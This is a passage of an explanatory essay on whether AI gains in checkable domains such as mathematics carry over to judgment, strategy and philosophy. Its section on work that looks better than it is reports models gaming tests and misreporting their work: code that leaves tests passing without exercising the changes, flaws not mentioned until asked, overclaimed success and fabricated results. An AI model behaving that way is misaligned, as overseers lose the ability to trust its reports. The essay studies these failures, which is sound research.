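$$\text{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

The copy trained by reinforcement learning scored 29 on the four easier tests. This is weak evidence of broad transfer, because nearly nine tenths of the improvement came from the questions about passages, where accuracy rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. A model of this size that gets only 10% on such questions may well be failing to answer in the expected form, so part of the improvement could just be better formatting. The score for following instructions hardly moved (69.2% to 70.0%).

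Transfer to other kinds of reasoning was larger. On four tests of science, coding, planning and medical knowledge, the average score rose from about 30% to 51%, with most of the gain coming from planning. The paper gives the second figure as 60%, but that doesn't match the average of its four scores. Transfer also seems to work in the other direction. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) describes a model that improved at mathematics even though its trainers had removed every mathematical example from its training data.

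However, all these tests have right answers. They show that training on one kind of checkable question helps with other kinds, but not that it improves judgment.

### Training on conversation instead

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested open-ended tasks as well. They noticed that earlier comparisons had changed the practice questions and the way answers were rewarded at the same time, so they varied the two separately. Every run started from the same small model (Qwen3-4B-Base) and used 5,000 practice questions and the same training algorithm.

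The questions came from competition mathematics, many academic subjects, or ordinary chatbot requests. The reward came from either an answer key or a reward model without access to the key. The table shows accuracy on a mathematics test and scores on two tests of open-ended conversation. Each conversation score is the share of answers that an LLM judge preferred to those of an older reference model.

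| Practice questions and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, answer key | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Many subjects, answer key | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Chatbot requests, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

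Training on checkable tasks clearly improves performance on some other tasks. Training only on mathematics, graded against an answer key, raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.6 points, compared with 56.9 points for training on chatbot requests. The gain from mathematics was therefore 45% of the gain from direct training, and on Arena-Hard it was 71%.

Something about reinforcement learning on mathematics helped the original model in a way that seeing conversations did not. When Yin and colleagues trained it to imitate 5,000 example conversations, its AlpacaEval score fell to 2.6%. This is evidence against the idea that the model didn't know how to hold a conversation and that any training would have taught it.

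More mathematics probably wouldn't have closed the gap. Yin and colleagues also tested General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained from the same starting point on 46 times as many questions with an answer key. It scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval and 65.0% on Arena-Hard, about the same as the models trained on 5,000 questions. Scores kept rising with more requests when models were trained on chatbot requests with a reward model. This is the best evidence against the idea that developers can wait for training on mathematics to improve everything else, although all of these models were tiny by the standards of 2026.

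The last row of the table is harder to explain. A model trained on chatbot requests, with no answer key, improved at mathematics almost exactly as much as one trained on mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may itself be able to distinguish correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning. Another possibility is that training elicited mathematical ability the model already had. Yin and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that elicitation isn't the whole explanation. If training had only made the model more likely to find answers it could already reach, giving the untrained model many attempts at each problem should have closed the gap, but the trained models stayed ahead even when every model had 32 attempts at each problem.

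The amount of training also matters. Each run involved about 61,000 attempts at answering questions, roughly 1% of the number in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. With that little practice, a model may mostly be learning general habits that are useful on all kinds of tasks, such as working carefully and finishing its answers. Longer training might teach it more that is specific to mathematics, which could transfer less.

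Some of the 61.2% conversation score of the model trained with the reward model could come from learning what graders like, because the reward model learned from human preferences and the LLM judge is supposed to predict them. The other model practised mathematics with an answer key, so its smaller improvement may be more trustworthy. Longer or more heavily formatted answers don't explain the gap between the two models, since it remained when Yin and colleagues used a version of Arena-Hard that adjusts for style (77.0% against 62.8%).

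On balance, these experiments suggest that practice on checkable tasks improves general reasoning, which in turn improves open-ended answers to some extent. The rest of the improvement came only when both the practice and the reward were open-ended.

### Turning judgment into a checklist

If judgment-heavy domains need their own feedback, developers have to get it from somewhere. They can train a forecasting model on resolved questions, but an essay or a plan has no such record. One popular answer is a rubric, a list of written criteria that an LLM judge applies one at a time. Training with a rubric works roughly like this:

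1. Experts (or another language model) write criteria for each practice question and give each criterion a weight.
2. The model in training writes several answers.
3. The judge reads each answer and decides whether it meets each criterion.
4. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met, $R = \sum_j w_j c_j \,/ \sum_j w_j$, where $w_j$ is the weight of a criterion and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge thinks the answer meets it and 0 otherwise.
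5. The training algorithm makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely, as it does with an answer key.

There are good reasons to have a judge grade answers against criteria written by experts. Judging whether an essay mentions the main counterargument is easier than judging whether the essay is good, so the judge should make fewer random errors. Experts also write the criteria only once, and the judge can then apply them to any number of answers. The judge doesn't have to be able to do the work itself, either. Toner says she is a terrible designer but can tell a professional logo from an amateur one.

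LLM judges do well when they can tell from the work itself whether it meets the criteria. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes a small preregistered test in which a judge checked a web form against five requirements, including an email field and between 40 and 80 words of text. The judge made no mistakes, while the system that had built the form accepted every attempt when it assessed its own work.

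A rubric can reward the wrong answer when its criteria describe signs of good work instead of the work itself. A rubric for advice to the furniture maker who is thinking of opening a second shop might give 4 points for explaining why sales are falling, 3 for estimating the cost of the shop, 2 for considering an alternative and 1 for saying how confident the adviser is. Suppose one answer carefully works out that his customers have moved online, and recommends building a website instead. It earns 6 points out of 10, because it leaves out the cost of a shop he shouldn't open and the adviser's confidence. Another answer includes a plausible sentence on each topic, recommends a shop in Leeds and earns all 10.

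Training would make the second kind of answer more common, so the advice would get worse while its scores rose, and the scores wouldn't show the problem. A developer who spotted this could add a criterion about websites, but that would fix only this one case. Good advice often depends on noticing something that whoever wrote the rubric didn't think of, so the rubric has no points for it.

### Work that looks better than it is

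In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt argued that something like this had already happened to the leading models. He had been running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects with little supervision. In his experience, AI systems were improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially where the work was hard to check.

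His examples are fairly mundane. He asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled simultaneous tasks. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without testing the new code. In its report, it described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old functions for compatibility. In another case, a model built a set of test questions that gave away part of the answer. When he asked to see some of the data, it showed him a neatly formatted sample without mentioning the problem, but it identified the flaw at once when he asked whether there were any issues.

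That last detail matters for transfer because the model could recognise bad work but didn't do so unless asked. Greenblatt thinks training on hard-to-check tasks probably caused this by rewarding models for skipping the difficult parts and not saying so. He also found that models barely seemed to try on conceptual and writing tasks that no program can grade.

Using a second copy of the model as a reviewer helped, but not enough. The reviewer sometimes accepted misleading reports, and often missed cheating unless told what kind to look for. Runs with cheating achieved less but looked better, so the reviewer's opinion could be a poor guide to real progress.

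Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced by April 2027, and about a 45% chance that it would almost completely disappear. Both forecasts cover tasks like his own, scaled up to match what future models can do. He thought similar problems would very likely persist on the tasks that are hardest to check, where experts often disagree, programs can't help and checking an answer may be nearly as hard as producing it.

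He acknowledges that this is one person's experience. He used two models from one company on unusually hard tasks, with long periods of unsupervised work. He expects that people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming see these problems much less. He had no controlled comparison between models, and his claim that appearance is improving faster than quality is an impression. He also can't see how Anthropic trains its models, so his explanation is partly a guess.

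### Replies from other users and developers

An employee of an AI company, commenting on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, accepted most of its description. They already knew that models make only a superficial effort on tasks that are hard to evaluate, but the post convinced them that this happens more than they had thought. They objected mainly to the post's emphasis. They thought the models seem to be following bad habits from training, without any long-term plan to deceive, and that such habits are easier to detect and measure.

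Another reply explains why training would produce those habits. Training can favor one strategy over another only if the grader can tell their results apart. On a hard-to-check task, the grader often can't tell whether a model succeeded or only looks successful, and looking successful usually takes less work.

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates this. Let $p$ be the chance that an honest attempt earns full marks, and $a$ the chance that a good-looking imitation does. Training favours imitation whenever $a > p$. With an answer key, $a$ is close to zero, so training favours honest work. With a weaker grader, $a$ might be 0.6, so a model whose honest attempts earn full marks 30% of the time learns to imitate, but at 80% it learns to do the work. Greater general capability therefore solves the problem on any fixed set of tasks. But developers keep moving on to harder tasks, where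 $p$ is low again and $a$ may be higher because the tasks are also harder to grade. This fits Greenblatt's report that the problems are worst near the limit of what a model can do.

Several people who replied had seen the same thing in their own work. One runs a company that uses AI to look for security flaws in software. When the models can't find a real flaw, they report trivial ones, such as that a page loading code from Google Analytics would be at risk if someone broke into Google Analytics. Much of the company's work is making each task resemble the ones the models probably trained on. This shouldn't be necessary if general skill transferred easily.

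According to the most hopeful reply, AI companies could collect delayed feedback on work such as strategy memos by having their models ask users weeks or months later how it turned out, though this won't work for conceptual questions, such as whether a research agenda makes sense.

Claude Opus 4.7 came out within days of the post, and one person who tried it found it less likely to stop partway through a job. They had also heard from a supplier of training tasks that Anthropic had issued new rules to discourage this. If that is right, the improvement came at least partly from better feedback on the specific problem. The improvement was incomplete, since Opus 4.7 still often tried to cheat on the impossible coding tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

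### Later measurements

Researchers have since confirmed that AI agents often overstate what they have done, though they haven't measured whether the appearance of the agents' work is improving faster than its quality. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI now report this behaviour in the documents that accompany their models. The agents in its tests weren't pressured or told to lie.

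*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts misleading claims by type, and the largest group, with 235 claims (69.3%), overstates success. In one case an agent's changes passed 225 tests and it reported that it was done, but it had put the changes in the wrong place, so the person who asked for them never got them. The tests checked the code but not its delivery. This happened in programming, where feedback is about as good as in any field. The 69.3% is a share of the misleading claims and doesn't show how often agents make them.

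The closest thing to a test of Greenblatt's main claim is *CURA* (2026), which compares two agents that operate a computer. It reports that qwen3.7-plus completed 290 of 361 tasks and UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 113.

| | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 290 of 361 | 113 of 361 |
| Claims of success | 331 | 214 |
| Share of those claims that were true | 80.7% | 44.9% |
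| Times it declared failure | 0 | 142 |

Someone who reads only the claims should trust the stronger agent more, since its claims are true far more often. But when it fails, it is much less likely to say so. These numbers imply that it claimed success on about 90% of the tasks it failed, compared with 48% for the weaker agent. *CURA* attributes the difference to capability, but a comparison of two agents from different developers can't establish that. Their training may have differed in many ways, including whether they were ever rewarded for declaring failure.

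Similar problems appear in research. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a review of earlier studies, cites a benchmark in which about 80% of the cases inspected contained fabricated or invalid experimental results. The agents tested were from 2025, and newer ones may be more careful.

These measurements can't show whether a model that does poor work on a hard-to-check task is unable to do better or isn't really trying, a distinction Dai made in his reply to Greenblatt. If the model isn't trying, the ability may already have transferred and developers need to bring it out; otherwise, they need to teach it. Dai suspects inability could be the more serious problem because it is harder to notice. People can catch a model cutting corners on easy tasks and train it to stop. But a model that tried hard and still got a difficult question wrong might produce an answer that looked right to both its users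 and itself, so asking it about problems wouldn't help.

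## How far philosophy resembles these domains

The main argument against using the four domains as a guide to philosophy is that bad philosophical reasoning may never fail in any way people can observe, whereas a bad forecast or business plan eventually fails and people can learn from the failure.

### Late outcomes and none

Carlsmith compares philosophy with other kinds of thinking that are hard to check. Nobody in 2025 could check the predictions in *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI might develop, but researchers can grade forecasters on shorter-term questions or ones whose answers are already known. Nobody can safely release a future model to test an argument that it won't kill everyone, but researchers can test similar arguments on systems that would do little harm if the argument failed. Philosophy, and especially ethics, has no such practice cases, because nobody ever observes the answers.

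Ethics has some easy cases. Almost everyone agrees that pointless cruelty is wrong, so a developer could train a model on agreed cases and see how it handles disputed ones. Carlsmith describes much of philosophy as extending concepts from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. But the agreed answers come from people's judgment rather than from events. People also have to judge whether a model has extended those answers correctly to harder cases, such as using pigs in medical experiments, and they disagree about those cases.

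Developers could also use the history of philosophy the way researchers backtest forecasters. They could hide everything written after 1960, say, and ask a model which arguments later philosophers would reject. Carlsmith accepts that people can learn how ethical thinking has changed and where philosophers have come to agree, but this leaves open whether the philosophers are right. A model trained on such data would learn to predict philosophers' views, which has the same weakness as grading research proposals by their resemblance to later papers.

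Philosophy may, almost by definition, lack outcomes to check its answers against. In AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, the philosopher David Manley, one of the judges, draws the line between physics and the philosophy of physics where no evidence could settle a question even in principle. He thinks the same is true where philosophy meets other sciences. If he is right, much of philosophy consists of questions for which this kind of feedback is unavailable.

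Carlsmith considers another possible difference. Whether a new technology is safe has an objective answer, so even alien species might come to agree on how to judge it. But the way people extend their moral concepts may depend on peculiarities of human psychology. If so, better reasoning alone wouldn't lead an AI system to the answers people would endorse. Carlsmith isn't sure how much harder this would make getting good philosophy from AI systems.

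### Which domain is the closest match

Philosophy has something in common with each of the four domains, but each also has some source of correction that philosophy lacks.

| Domain | What philosophy shares with it | What philosophy lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Weighing conflicting evidence, and being no more confident than the evidence allows | Thousands of resolved questions, and records of how often similar things happened |
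| Literary writing | Quality that practised readers see best, and close attention to language | Readers whose response is part of what the work is for |
| Strategic advice | Finding the right question, and noticing what everyone has assumed | Profits and losses, however noisy |
| Research taste | Judging which ideas are worth pursuing before anyone has worked them out | Experiments that can put an end to a bad idea |

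Of the four domains, literary writing has the feedback most like philosophy's, since expert opinion is the only standard in both. But unlike a story, a philosophical theory has to be true to succeed, so a model that learned to write stories that move good readers might learn very little about whether an argument is sound.

Research taste is probably the best match for philosophy overall. A philosopher deciding whether an objection is fatal or can be answered with a small change makes much the same kind of judgment as a research supervisor looking at a strange result. The resemblance is closest in choosing questions and directing projects, and weakest in picking the better of two methods, which experiments can settle.

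Of these domains, forecasting is probably the least like philosophy, but it has by far the best evidence of AI progress. Directing research and framing strategic problems are much closer to philosophy, but the evidence on them is thin.

### Rules borrowed from other fields

One critic replied to Dai that philosophers get feedback indirectly, by borrowing methods that have worked elsewhere. People learn rules of thumb from their successes and failures in science and practical life, then try them on questions about the mind, where the rules sometimes work but more often fail. On this account, good philosophy requires a good stock of such rules, a sense of when to use them, and some luck.

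Dai asked for examples, because this didn't match his experience. He had become interested in probability, decision theory and how to reason about one's own place in the universe, and he couldn't see which rules from domains with feedback he had used. At most, he might have thought that computer science was exciting and worth trying on philosophical problems. A rule that coarse can't explain how detailed philosophical reasoning works, or help anyone make AI systems good at it.

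One of the critic's examples was the Dutch book, an idea from betting. Someone who gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If they buy both, they spend $1.20 and get back $1 whatever the weather. Philosophers use the same reasoning to argue that anyone's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, even if the person never bets. The critic's other example was Socrates, who suggested that virtue is much the same in men and women because health and strength are.

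Carlsmith also thinks that philosophy plausibly includes rules borrowed from fields with clearer answers, such as a preference for simple theories. AI systems that are good at science should already know these rules, which is a reason to expect some transfer to philosophy. But we know from betting only that the Dutch book argument works for bets. It may not hold for beliefs on which nobody could ever settle a bet, and virtue may not be like health. The critic concluded from this that philosophers make bigger mistakes the further they move from the areas where experience has tested their rules. An AI system in this position might build philosophical arguments easily but have trouble knowing which ones to distrust.

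### Logic and consistency

Philosophers can also check arguments for logical mistakes, and a computer can do this quickly. But philosophers usually disagree about something else. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, give a deliberately silly example, which claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
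2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie really does have a moral duty to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, since the conclusion must be true if the premises are. But a proof checker can't decide the important question, which is whether both premises are really factual. The first premise only reports what somebody believes, so it's a mistake to criticize it for containing an "ought". The second is easier to criticize for hiding a moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

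Checking for consistency has a similar limit. Someone might believe that equal pain matters equally in any creature, that pigs can suffer as much as people do, and that experiments are acceptable on pigs but would be wrong on people because of the pain. Logic can show that at least one of these beliefs is mistaken, but giving up any one of them would remove the conflict, so deciding which to give up takes philosophical judgment.

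These checks still matter because they would catch many bad arguments, and AI systems can apply them more persistently than people can. Developers can also use them to train AI systems.

### Recognising good philosophy

Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog both hope to use people's ability to recognise better philosophy than they can write. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, whose work is much easier to recognise as very good than to match.

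Most people who read Parfit already know that he is famous. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) defends relying on such signals of quality. If a demanding journal publishes an argument, or a respected colleague has chosen the words with care, readers have some evidence that it deserves their attention. Using that evidence is sensible when nobody has time to read everything. But it also means that readers may be worse than they think at recognising good philosophy from the text alone, as they would have to when grading an AI system.

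Dai thinks people often fail at this, and he cites Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone, or take it along with a second box that contains $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Dai thinks taking both boxes is a mistake, but many professional philosophers would do so. They dispute that it is a mistake, so the example counts against them only if Dai is right. But whoever is right, many experts have considered the correct argument and rejected it.

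People may be better at judging arguments than conclusions, though. Cooper and colleagues tested this on 52 criticisms of philosophical and similar arguments. Four people rated all of them, and two more rated some. At first they disagreed about many, often because they had understood a text differently. After seven or eight hours of meetings, they disagreed strongly about only three. They largely agreed on the strength of one criticism while disagreeing about whether its conclusion was right.

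This is good evidence that people can grade philosophical reasoning without first settling the question. But the raters were collaborators with similar interests, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. Long discussions can also spread mistakes between people, although the raters were told not to change their minds merely because others disagreed.

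### Philosophy as clarifying language

All this assumes that philosophers are trying to build correct theories. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought their proper job was to clarify language and resolve the confusions it causes. One critic of both Dai and Williamson points out that, if Wittgenstein was right, language models may soon match the best people at philosophy. People already use the models to clarify and criticise writing, the models get better at this as developers make them larger, and AI companies have strong reasons to want that improvement.

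If philosophy's task were to clear up confusions, it would be much more like the domains where AI does well. There would even be quick feedback, since people can say whether they still feel confused. But this feedback could mislead, because a confident explanation can make people feel that a confusion is resolved when it isn't.

A Wittgensteinian philosopher should be good at clearing up the muddle in the Aunt Dahlia example, which depends on the difference between making a moral claim and reporting that somebody believes it. The raters who scored the tempting criticism gave it an overall mark of 0 or 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, gave it 0.9. The model recognized that the premise describes a belief, but still decided that the "ought" inside the belief made the criticism nearly decisive. The example shows that a model that writes clear, fluent prose can miss a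 confusion about language, but not how often models fail, because Cooper and colleagues picked it as one of the model's largest errors.

A Wittgensteinian might also answer a different question from the one most people are asking. An AI system that helped people think clearly could be very useful and still leave them not knowing how to treat animals or how much future people matter. Some of those questions may rest on confusion, but it would take a good philosophical argument to show which ones.

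### How well models judge arguments

Cooper and colleagues also ran the most careful direct test so far. They collected 951 criticisms of 442 short texts about decision theory, ethics, the philosophy of mind, AI safety, politics and other subjects. People gave each criticism an overall mark and rated it from 0 to 1 for qualities such as how successful it was and how central its target was to the original argument. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the criticisms, so the results mostly measure agreement with her.

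Earlier datasets, including one on problems like Newcomb's, consisted largely of questions about what a given theory recommends or which side a model prefers. A model can answer the first kind from a textbook, and its answers to the second kind show its opinions rather than its skill. Rating criticisms is closer to what philosophers do when they referee a paper.

The main score is based on pairs of criticisms of the same text. Suppose Cooper gave two criticisms overall marks of 0.9 and 0.3. A model that put them in the same order would lose nothing, one that reversed them would lose 0.6, and one that rated them equally would lose 0.3. The table shows the average loss for some of OpenAI's models.

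| Model | Version | Average loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ratings | | 0.173 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2023 | 0.158 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.146 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.122 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.094 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.080 |

Anthropic's models improved too, from 0.148 for Claude 3 Opus to 0.090 for Claude Opus 4.1. The ranking mostly followed general capability, although Cooper and colleagues had worried that training models to please users or avoid controversy would make the stronger ones worse at this. The result supports the view that judgment improves with general capability.

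But GPT-5 still did worse than the human raters. On a second measure, which compares the ratings themselves and not just their order, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings of 209 criticisms differed from Cooper's by an average of 0.139, and GPT-5's differed by 0.208. Comparisons with two other human raters gave similar gaps. Cooper and colleagues conclude that the best models were beginning to approach expert performance.

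The dataset could make the models look better than they are. Models wrote about half of the criticisms, and most of those are weak, so a model could do fairly well by marking down anything that sounds like AI writing. But the researchers deliberately added criticisms on which the best AI judges disagreed, which makes the test harder for models.

Cooper and colleagues compared several models with and without extended reasoning, which developers train mainly on mathematics and code. Extended reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.1's loss slightly, from 0.090 to 0.086, but increased Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Most such differences were within the margin of error. Their best guess is that this training doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

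That guess may be too pessimistic. The models explained their ratings step by step even with extended reasoning switched off, so the comparison may show only that thinking for longer doesn't help. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to reason, also did much better than GPT-4.1, which wasn't and was released the same week (0.094 against 0.127). The two models may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove transfer either.

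### How well models write philosophy

Writing philosophy is a different skill from judging it. In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked philosophy students and scholars in China to mark answers to philosophical questions each year from 2023 to 2025, without knowing who had written them. Eleven people with philosophy doctorates wrote the human answers. In 2023 GPT-3.5 averaged 2.85 out of 5 and the experts averaged 3.45. GPT-4 averaged 3.75 to the experts' 3.82 in 2024, and GPT-4.5 averaged 4.35 to the experts' 3.91 in 2025.

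One preprint compared AI systems with academic philosophers under conditions that favored the AI. Taken at face value, its results show that AI systems overtook the philosophers in 2025, at about the time they reached gold-level results at the Mathematical Olympiad. But each expert answered a single question and received 40 yuan (about $6) a year for taking part, so few of them can have done their best work. Only 16 people signed up to mark the answers, more than half of them were students, and some later dropped out. The preprint also describes its statistical analysis as unfinished.

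In the 2025 marks, GPT-4.5's lead was largest for coherence (4.7 against 4.0) and smallest for originality (3.8 against 3.6). We would expect this if models learn to write well-organised prose before they learn to have new ideas.

In interviews, the same markers insisted that AI lacked depth and originality. They may have been prejudiced, since they gave the AI higher marks when they didn't know which answers it had written. Or they may have been judging how AI responds to objections, which a single answer can't show. One participant had challenged a model's argument about free will and found that it either repeated its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory. Philosophers spend much of their time answering objections, and the blind test didn't require the models to do this.

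Bentham's Bulldog estimates that current models are better at philosophy than most undergraduates and worse than doctoral students. This is one person's impression, and it fits the results of Cooper and colleagues better than those of Meng and colleagues. The newest model in either study is GPT-5, from August 2025, so neither study shows how well 2026 models do.

### Proposals for better tests

Several of the 90 essays entered in the AI Impacts competition suggest ways to measure progress. Gabriel Recchia proposed building datasets for skills that wise judgment requires, such as spotting misleading statements and noticing when small errors are adding up. The datasets would cover several subjects, so researchers could test whether a model applies a skill it learned in one subject to the others. This would measure transfer directly, at least for errors that people know how to find.

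Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel suggested testing whether models can draw conclusions from premises learned in separate contexts. Manley objected that deduction is not especially philosophical. A philosopher can usually present the same argument either as a strict deduction from doubtful premises or as a weaker inference from safer ones. A model could therefore do well on the test without having learned how to decide which premises to believe.

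Richard Yetter Chappell imagined an AI system that maps the philosophical literature and shows which objections nobody has answered. He wanted this partly so that philosophers would get credit for filling real gaps. Experts could also use the map to test AI systems, by asking them to answer those objections and grading the replies. This would reward something closer to progress than a test of how much a system's output resembles existing papers.

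A benchmark can also test knowledge of a philosophical view separately from the ability to use it. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for theories about the nature and sources of law, with one task for understanding the theories and another for applying them in legal reasoning. Language models are trained on many textbooks, so a good summary of a theory isn't evidence that a model can reason with it.

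The Manifold prediction-market question *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?* proposes a contest in which three judges each rank one original AI idea alongside three ideas from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. The judges wouldn't already know the encyclopedia's ideas, so they couldn't favor them for being famous. The AI would pass if at least two judges put its idea anywhere but last. That is a low standard, because the AI would pass about 84% of the time if the rankings were random. Even so, the market at one point put the chance of success at only 15%.

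The most promising contest is probably Goodsell and Thornley's *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026), for essays that are mainly AI-generated. The judges include well-known philosophers such as David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves. Entries are due by 31 October 2026, and the organisers expect to announce results at the end of January 2027. Because the contest has no human-written essays for comparison, the judges' opinions will be more informative than the ranking. Entrants may give the AI some guidance and choose the best of many attempts, so their own taste may deserve part of the credit. They have to explain how they produced each essay, which should help outsiders judge how much their taste contributed.

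### From four domains to one

Bayes' rule can show how much evidence from the four domains could change someone's mind about philosophy. In this example, philosophy lags if, without a special effort, AI systems match good philosophers at least three years after they match mathematicians of similar standing. Suppose someone starts with a 50% chance that philosophy will lag (the numbers here are invented). They then estimate how likely each domain's record would be if philosophy were going to lag, and how likely it would be if it weren't.

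| Domain | Chance of this record if philosophy will lag | Chance if it won't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Literary writing | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Strategic advice | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Research taste | 60% | 30% | 2 |

Forecasting counts against a lag here, because general models caught up on ordinary questions. The other three count in favour, because models did worse, or nobody has shown that they do well, where feedback is weakest. If the four records were independent, the person could simply multiply:

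$$\text{odds of a lag} = \frac{50\%}{50\%} \times 0.67 \times 2 \times 1.5 \times 2 \approx 4$$

Odds of 4 to 1 are the same as a probability of 80%, which looks like a large change.

But the records aren't independent. The same few companies built most of the models with similar methods, and one cause, such as researchers testing old models, could explain several disappointing results at once. If the evidence from each pair of $n$ domains has a correlation of $\rho$, a simple correction replaces the combined ratio $L$ with

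$$L^{\,1/(1+(n-1)\rho)}$$

With four domains and a correlation of one third, the exponent is one half, so the ratio falls from 4 to 2 and the probability to 67%. The formula is exact only for one simple statistical model, but any reasonable correction for positive correlation would shrink the update.

The person may also doubt that the four domains have anything to do with philosophy. Suppose they give the analogy a 60% chance of being good enough to learn from. If it isn't, they should stay at 50%. Assuming that the record doesn't make the analogy itself more or less believable, their final probability is

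$$0.6 \times 67\% + 0.4 \times 50\% = 60\%$$

The change has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 10, and even the size of the 10-point change depends on how they read the three disappointing records. If they think most of the weak results come from old models and missing tests, they might give each of those domains a ratio of only 1.2. The same calculation then ends at 51%, so they have learned almost nothing about philosophy.

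Results from testing AI on philosophy directly don't need to be discounted for a doubtful analogy. If one such result were twice as likely if philosophy will lag as if it won't, it would raise the person's probability that philosophy will lag from 50% to 67%. That is a larger change than all four domains produce together after the corrections. But the person would still have to trust the people who graded the philosophy.
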